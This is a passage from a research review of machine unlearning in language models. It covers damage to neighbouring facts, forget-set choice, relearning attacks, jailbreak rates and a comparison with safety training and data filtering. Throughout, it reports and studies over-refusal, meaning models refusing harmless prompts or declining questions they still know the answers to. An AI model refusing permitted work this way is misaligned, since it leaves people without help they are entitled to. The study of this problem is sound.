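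Gemma's perfect score for forgetting is a sign of collapse. A route counts as fully cut if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and Gemma changed its answer to every question near the topic and failed every reasoning task. It still scored 73.8 percent on MMLU. The same treatment damaged Qwen much less, but its performance also fell far more on questions near the topic than on MMLU.

To select supporting facts, Wang and colleagues look for the cheapest way to break every route, where the cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose that a model can infer the sibling relation through Arthur, from facts it holds with confidence 0.9 and 0.4, or through Molly, from facts with confidence 0.8 and 0.7. Removing all four costs 2.8. Removing the weaker fact on each route costs 1.1 and breaks both. (The numbers are invented.)

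On Gemma, this selection prevented the collapse but left many more routes open. The runs also differ in training length, because Wang and colleagues kept the last of five passes with accuracy above 80 percent on a separate utility test, or the best pass if none met that threshold. This difference in length may explain why the model asked to forget more kept slightly more nearby answers than the one that had unlearned only the targets.

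A deletion request can also include facts the model never knew, because a person asking for the removal of personal details can't see which ones the model has memorised. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The model had learned ten facts about each author. One request listed five of them, and a broader request added five facts the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers during gradient ascent.

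| Training steps | Narrow request: requested facts | Narrow request: retained authors | Broad request: requested known facts | Broad request: retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.749 | 0.410 | 0.485 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.435 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.292 | 0.412 |

After 60 steps, including the unknown facts in the request had barely improved forgetting but had cut the probability of retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412. Stopping the broad run earlier doesn't solve the problem. At 48 steps, it had forgotten slightly less than the narrow run, and its retained answers were still far less probable.

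Word overlap fell only slightly, from 0.640 under the narrow request to 0.609 under the broad one. The model could often still produce much of the right wording, so these probabilities are better read as a sign of weakened knowledge than as a count of lost answers.

Kim and colleagues explain the result with gradients. The gradient of a memorised fact is fairly specific to that fact, but an unknown fact has no memory to remove, so its gradient overlaps broadly with those of the retained answers. They checked this on larger forget sets written by language models. When 91 percent of a set was unknown to the target model, the gradient of the unknown part had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the retain gradient, and unlearning raised the retain loss by 3.53. Their own method is to question the target model and drop answers that it doesn't repeat consistently. This reduced the unknown share to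 54 percent, the cosine similarity to 0.28 and the rise in retain loss to 0.11.

A well-chosen forget set didn't prevent over-refusal, though. When Kim and colleagues trained models on "I don't know" replies, word overlap on retained authors was between 0.02 and 0.05 for every forget set, including the benchmark's own. The probability of the correct answers stayed around 0.7 or higher. Low overlap with high probability usually means that a model is refusing questions it still knows the answers to.

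These studies disagree about how much damage broader unlearning does, partly because their tests differ in how closely they relate to the forgotten material. *UIPE* found little damage on a distantly related test, and Gemma's MMLU score alone would have suggested much the same. The studies also remove different kinds of facts. Kim and colleagues' invented authors have few links to anything else, whereas the characters in Harry Potter are connected through families, schools and events, so removing a large part of that network is likely to affect the rest. Adding facts the model knows to the set it must forget at least removes something that could help recover the target, but adding facts it doesn't know does damage with almost no benefit.

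Kim and colleagues also cast doubt on a premise of *UIPE*, that unlearning a target fact also weakens the facts that support it. On that premise, *UIPE* extends the weight change that gradient ascent has already made. If a supporting fact's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the update, making the update 50% longer raises its effect along that gradient from 0.3 to 0.45. The effect on any harmless neighbour with the same cosine increases equally. In Kim and colleagues' narrow run, known facts about the target authors that the request had left out fell to a probability of 0.624, hardly lower than the 0.658 for facts about other authors. The decline in related facts was therefore mostly general decay. Logically linked facts may behave differently, but a test needs unrelated facts as a control.

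Adding more targets can weaken forgetting. As the number of Harry Potter targets rose from 50 to 100 to 200, the average score for weakened routes on Qwen fell from 99 to 92 to 73 percent. Singh and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they doubled the number of famous people that JensUn had to remove from ten to twenty without changing its settings. The share of forget questions the model answered rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent. The loss on neighbour questions fell from 18 to 13 points, but on a fill-in-the-blank version it grew from 19 to 22 points.

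### The pressure from recovery tests

Developers also have reason to push harder because gentle unlearning often doesn't last. Singh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their unlearned models on 200 questions about unrelated subjects such as biology and sport. The gradient difference model revealed 2 percent of the facts before this training and 51 percent after it. For JensUn, the figure rose only from 0 to 3 percent. Fine-tuning on JensUn's own retain set, a harder test, brought back 23 percent.

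Unlearning with JensUn for 400 steps instead of 200 reduced recovery from the retain set from 23 percent to 3 percent and raised the win rate from 0.48 to 0.53. The extra steps seem to have done little harm here, although a win rate on everyday requests doesn't measure the effect on neighbour questions. With gradient difference, the longer run left recovery unchanged at 53 percent and lowered the win rate from 0.22 to 0.15.

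Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark that combines recovery tests with indirect questions. Instead of asking for someone's nationality, for example, a question might ask which continent the person's country is in. The benchmark uses six logical forms, including chains of facts, elimination of alternatives and reasoning back from a false consequence. Its forgetting score is

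1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

Qian and colleagues compared six unlearning methods on three models. PALU was the strongest on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of facts from Wikidata. It makes the model uncertain about the first tokens of an answer and about its most likely candidates. PALU scored 93.0 percent on forgetting, and no recovery method brought back more than 12.9 percent of the forgotten answers, but the model kept only 49.9 percent of its original performance on BBH. With RMU, the model kept 99.2 percent, but it forgot little and the forgetting was easy to reverse.

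The loss of reasoning makes the 93.0 percent hard to interpret. Indirect questions require reasoning, so a model that reasons badly will get more of them wrong even if it still knows the facts. PALU's score also varied by question type, from 80.6 percent down to −26.0 percent in a breakdown for the same Llama model on an unnamed dataset. The negative score means that accuracy on one type of question improved.

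Qian and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of forgetting, robustness and utility, in which improving one worsens the others. None of the six methods they compared achieved all three, but this doesn't show that none of them could, because the comparison gives only one setting for each method on each model and dataset. It therefore can't show whether a gentler run of PALU would have kept most of the forgetting with much less damage. The utility test also covers material far from the forgotten facts, and the benchmark has no score for neighbour questions.

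### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Some changes in the sweeps improved both scores, such as raising NPO's retain weight. In Ling and colleagues' direction test, damage also differed greatly at the same level of forgetting. But those methods may have started far from the best achievable curve. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask when even the best possible training step must harm retained data.

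Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain data. A small weight change Δw raises the forget loss by about g_f · Δw and the retain loss by about g_r · Δw. At each step, their method, HAMU, solves this problem:

minimise g_r · Δw, subject to g_f · Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

Q is the amount of forgetting the developer requires, and R is the maximum step length. Chen and colleagues derive the exact solution. If a step chosen only to lower the retain loss also produces at least Q forgetting, HAMU takes it. Otherwise, HAMU moves along g_f just far enough to reach Q and uses the rest of the step to lower the retain loss in a direction that doesn't affect forgetting.

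Their condition for unavoidable damage becomes easier to read if q is the demand as a share of the most forgetting that a step of length R could produce, so q = Q / (R‖g_f‖). With c for the cosine similarity of the two gradients, the retain loss must rise whenever

c > √(1 − q²)

If the developer demands half of the maximum, damage is unavoidable only when the cosine is above 0.87. That threshold falls to 0.44 at 90 percent of the maximum and to 0.14 at 99 percent. Gentle unlearning can therefore avoid damage when the data are moderately similar, even if strong unlearning can't. If a whole request had the cosine of 0.84 that Kim and colleagues measured for unknown facts, some damage would become unavoidable at about 54 percent of the maximum. At their lower figure of 0.28, the developer could go up to 96 percent before damage became unavoidable.

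Chen and colleagues varied each demand in experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised Q, the amount of forgetting demanded, the forget loss rose almost exactly in proportion and performance on the retained data improved less. In a second version of HAMU, they instead demanded a minimum improvement on the retained data, and raising that demand reduced forgetting. Both declines were gradual. A higher Q also reached a given level of forgetting in fewer passes, so developers who can train for longer can preserve some utility by choosing a lower Q.

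How well the methods could forget without harming performance on the retained data depended on how similar the forget set was to that data. When the forget set was a single class of photographs, HAMU and gradient difference improved both losses. When three quarters of it came from a random mixture of the data, most other methods failed at one goal or the other, but HAMU still made progress on one without hurting the other. When the whole forget set was a random mixture, the version of HAMU that prioritizes forgetting reduced performance on the retained data, and the version that prioritizes utility failed to forget.

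They also tested HAMU on a Llama 2 model and a version of TOFU. It lowered the average retain loss while raising the forget loss, even when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. This is evidence that the trade-off doesn't always apply, but the main comparison uses average losses and doesn't separately test neighbour questions. An average can improve while the answers closest to the topic get worse, and as the 20-token example showed, a small change in loss can hide a refusal. The theory also covers only one small step at a time, and in the photograph experiments the two goals conflicted more as unlearning went on.

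Null-space projection applies similar geometry inside a layer. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If the columns of a matrix K are the layer's inputs on retained text, a weight change Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves the layer's output on that text unchanged, because (W + Δ)K = WK. Training can keep ΔK = 0 by removing from every update the part that acts on the columns of K.

For example, suppose that a retained question produces the input (1, 0), a forget question produces (0.6, 0.8), and a neighbour question outside the retain set produces (0.8, 0.6). If an ordinary update in the direction of the forget input changes the forget output by 1, it also changes the retained output by 0.6 and the neighbour's by 0.96. After projection, the update has to be (0, 1.25) to have the same effect on the forget question. The retained output no longer changes, but the neighbour's still changes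 by 0.75. The closer the forget input is to the protected ones, the larger the update has to be. If the forget input were (0.96, 0.28), the update would be (0, 3.57) and the neighbour's output would change by 2.14.

Another approach is to undo drift after training by moving the weights back towards their original values wherever this doesn't restore the forgotten answers. Suppose unlearning has moved two weights by 3 and 4, and only the first affects the forget loss. Restoring the second reduces the total distance moved from 5 to 3 without weakening forgetting. *UIPE* does the reverse, lengthening the whole update so that the model also forgets supporting facts. Restoring weights should help most when the drift is a by-product of training, as when a long run continues after the model has forgotten its target. It can help much less with a neighbour question that depends on the same weights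 as the forgotten fact, since restoring those weights would bring back both answers.

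## How unlearning compares with safety training and with filtered training data

Developers have two other ways to stop a chatbot from giving out hazardous knowledge. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, or remove the dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Safety training also causes over-refusal, so judging unlearning by its side effects requires comparing them with those of the alternatives.

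### Over-refusal from safety training

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion weights on 20,000 general instructions. They added 100 to 2,000 dangerous requests paired with safe replies, most of which were refusals. 500 to 1,000 of these examples were enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

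Broad tests did not reveal this problem, and they often don't with unlearning either. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples scored 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for the model trained with none.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives another example of a question that safety-trained models may refuse, "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that safety training links refusals to all the cues in a dangerous request, including the harmless ones. The harmless cues resemble the accidental triggers that unlearning can create, but they cause a refusal rather than disrupt the model's internal state.

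Over-refusal is still a problem in 2026. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 leading models for help with protein design. Each of their 47 sets of three prompts kept the task the same but changed the target, for example from a human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium and then to a bacterial toxin. Individual models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of the prompts outright. Developers may want some of these refusals, since a third of the prompts involve toxins or the most dangerous pathogens. But the model that refused most must have refused at least 84 percent of the prompts about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused all the others.

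Weidener and colleagues also use Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts, so it probably refused more harmless ones.

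Over-refusal also varies by subject. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates on prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

### Direct comparisons

Two studies compared unlearning with safety training on the same models. One found mixed results, and the other found a clear advantage for unlearning. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and used 1,000 ordinary conversations as the retain set. They then tested the models on 100 other harmful requests combined with ten handwritten jailbreaks. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts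 that sound dangerous.

Circuit breaking, one of the methods they tested, is similar to RMU and makes the model's internal states for harmful answers perpendicular to the original ones. Safe Unlearning combines an NPO-style forget loss with ordinary training on refusals. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | Mistral: successful jailbreaks | Mistral: harmless prompts refused | Llama: successful jailbreaks | Llama: harmless prompts refused |
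|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 74.2 | 2.8 | 67.8 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 27.3 | 5.6 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Preference training, gentle | 7.7 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| Preference training, strong | 0.4 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 7.4 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 29.6 |

Ordinary training on refusals caused little over-refusal, but more than half of the jailbreaks still worked on the Llama model. Safe Unlearning blocked nearly all of them but refused almost seven times as many harmless prompts. The two methods differ in how they balance blocking jailbreaks against answering harmless prompts, so this comparison doesn't show that unlearning itself causes more over-refusal. The strength of training matters a lot, since the stronger version of preference training refused four times as many harmless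 prompts as the gentle one on Llama.

Some methods that gave similar protection against jailbreaks differed in how often they led to over-refusal. On Mistral, about the same share of jailbreaks got past gentle preference training and circuit breaking, but the model refused 44 of the 250 harmless prompts after the former and 25 after the latter. On Llama, three methods blocked more than 99 percent of jailbreaks. Strong preference training and Safe Unlearning, which both trained the model on refusals, had over-refusal rates of 35.6 and 29.6 percent. RMU's rate was 11.6 percent, still nearly three times that of the model without safety data.

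Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless questions related to the material they had unlearned. For example, one harmful answer had recommended a virtual private network (VPN) for hiding illegal downloads, so they asked about legal uses of a VPN. After Safe Unlearning, the Llama model gave useful answers to 97 percent of these questions and the Mistral model to 99 percent, so unlearning can have lowered this rate by at most three percentage points. The same Llama model refused nearly 30 percent of the XSTest prompts, however, so its refusals seem to have depended more on how dangerous a question sounded than on the knowledge needed to answer it.

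In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) report the result that favours unlearning. They trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on the safety dataset VLGuard. Its requests that open with "Share" are always unsafe, and more than 80 percent of its safe questions open with "What". The table gives results in percent, including on SPA-VL, a dataset they did not use for training.

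| Method | VLGuard: unsafe replies | VLGuard: harmless questions refused | The same, opening with "Share" | SPA-VL: unsafe replies | SPA-VL: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 46.4 | 14.7 |
| Safety training | 0.2 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 14.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 18.1 |

The safety-trained model had learned to use a request's first word as a shortcut for whether to refuse. When the researchers reworded harmless questions to begin with "Share", it refused 92 percent of them. When they reworded unsafe requests to begin with "What" and tried each one three times, 55 percent drew an unsafe reply at least once.

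The 84-point reduction in needless refusals that Chen and colleagues emphasize comes from the "Share" test, which exploits a quirk of one dataset. On VLGuard's ordinary harmless questions, the difference was only about three points. The SPA-VL result is more convincing because the unlearned models refused about a quarter as many harmless questions as the safety-trained model, while giving only slightly more unsafe replies.

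But a low refusal rate doesn't show that the replies were useful. Chen and colleagues found that the RMU model refused only 5 percent of unsafe requests and answered 94 percent with irrelevant text. On harmless questions they counted only refusals, so they would have missed irrelevant replies. RMU may have linked the word "Share" to a disrupted state, as it did with "Challenger", and this test couldn't detect that. Accuracy on four general sets of image questions fell by less than two points, which rules out a general collapse but not damage on topics close to the unsafe ones.

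### Why removing an answer may need less refusal

Safety training has to teach a model which questions to refuse, and the model can learn to base refusals on any feature that separates the refused questions from the others in its training data, even an opening word. Suppression unlearning acts on the answers instead. Questions about killing weeds and killing a person may share a verb, but their answers have little in common.

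Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this difference in the internal states of a Llama model. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful question greatly changed the model's internal state for the question, but the states for harmful answers stayed close together and apart from those for harmless ones. A method that suppresses harmful answers can therefore cover many versions of a question without having to recognise each one.

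*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the replies used in safety training into a refusal statement and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals. Suppression unlearning doesn't train the model on such statements.

This is consistent with the spread of refusals after refusal-target unlearning. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training on refusals uses the same loss as "I don't know" training with an ordinary retain loss, but applies it to harmful questions instead of forget questions. Safe Unlearning also trains on refusals, which may explain much of its over-refusal on Llama. Over-refusal therefore depends more on whether a method teaches refusals than on whether it counts as unlearning.

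Suppression can still increase refusals in a model that can already refuse. In an invented example, a chatbot answers a borderline question 90 percent of the time, refuses 8 percent of the time and says something else 2 percent of the time. If unlearning makes the answer ten times less likely relative to the other replies, the refusal rate rises to 8 / (9 + 8 + 2), or 42 percent. This may explain why RMU raised over-refusal on Llama and why Chen and colleagues' NPO model refused 51 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 6 percent for the original.

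Some spillover is useful when the aim is safety. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to unlearn answers to only 100 harmful requests, and the protection extended to requests outside the training set. In one unseen harmful answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of the first word in an answer about Japanese business etiquette barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. Developers want forgetting to spread to related dangers but not to harmless questions. Etiquette is too unrelated to the harmful requests to show where the spread stops.

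### Filtering the training data

A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. This example comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that tested filtering training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They used another language model to collect key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed about 35 million documents, or 8.42 percent of those in the main training phase.

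The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. For the final phase, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding a second stage, in which a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples re-checked the flagged documents. This kept nearly half of them, lowering the share removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. The classifier required less than one percent of the computation used to train the model.

The table gives scores, in percent, from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The first two columns show results on hazardous biology, once with the answer options shown to the model and once with each possible answer scored separately. HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events.

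| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, scored separately | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Keyword filter, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 |

Filtering had little effect on general ability, lowering the MMLU score by 0.1 points with the classifier and by 1.7 without it. Circuit breaking removed more of the hazardous knowledge as measured by the multiple-choice test but less as measured by the other test, and it lowered the HellaSwag score by five points.

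O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which are among the general tests on which they report only minor effects. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. But we would most expect damage in those two subjects, as with the unlearned Zephyr model.

These tests can't measure refusals either, because the models have had no chat training and, according to the model card, often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. The experiment shows that filtering can preserve a model's knowledge of textbook biology, but we still don't know how a chatbot built on such a model would reply to a harmless question about viruses.

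Ling and colleagues used the filtered model as their reference for RA² because they assumed that filtered and unfiltered models should answer harmless questions similarly. Their comparison is a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions the filtered model got right.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows how filtering can preserve flexibility. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use the text. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the summary contained the answer. This failure is a safeguard if the text is dangerous, but it could also stop a doctor from getting help with a harmless paper on a related subject. With filtering, a company could give only trusted users access to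 a database of sensitive material.

Filtering also reduces the need for stronger unlearning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous biology text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in these models either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

However, filtering can't replace the other two approaches in every case. It can't delete one person's data from a model that has already been trained. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar limit with unlearning, which often failed on requests for prejudiced articles because there are so many ways to write one. For requests like these, developers still need safety training and have to deal with its over-refusal.

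### Released models

No developer appears to have published near-topic tests of an unlearned model in public use. Slightly more information is available about filtering. In 2025 EleutherAI wrote that some companies reported filtering their training data for safety, but that none had described their method, how much data they removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. O'Brien later noted in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic had released a paper on filtering with results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

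Refusals by deployed chatbots can't fill this gap because they have too many possible causes. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code. They attribute the high refusal rate to the service they used to access the models rather than to the models' weights. When they changed the general instructions given to five models, refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models but by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

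A chatbot that won't discuss a virus may be refusing because of its safety training, a separate filter or its instructions, so the refusal alone doesn't show that the model has undergone unlearning. To isolate the effect of unlearning, researchers would need to compare two versions of the chatbot that differ only in whether they have undergone it.
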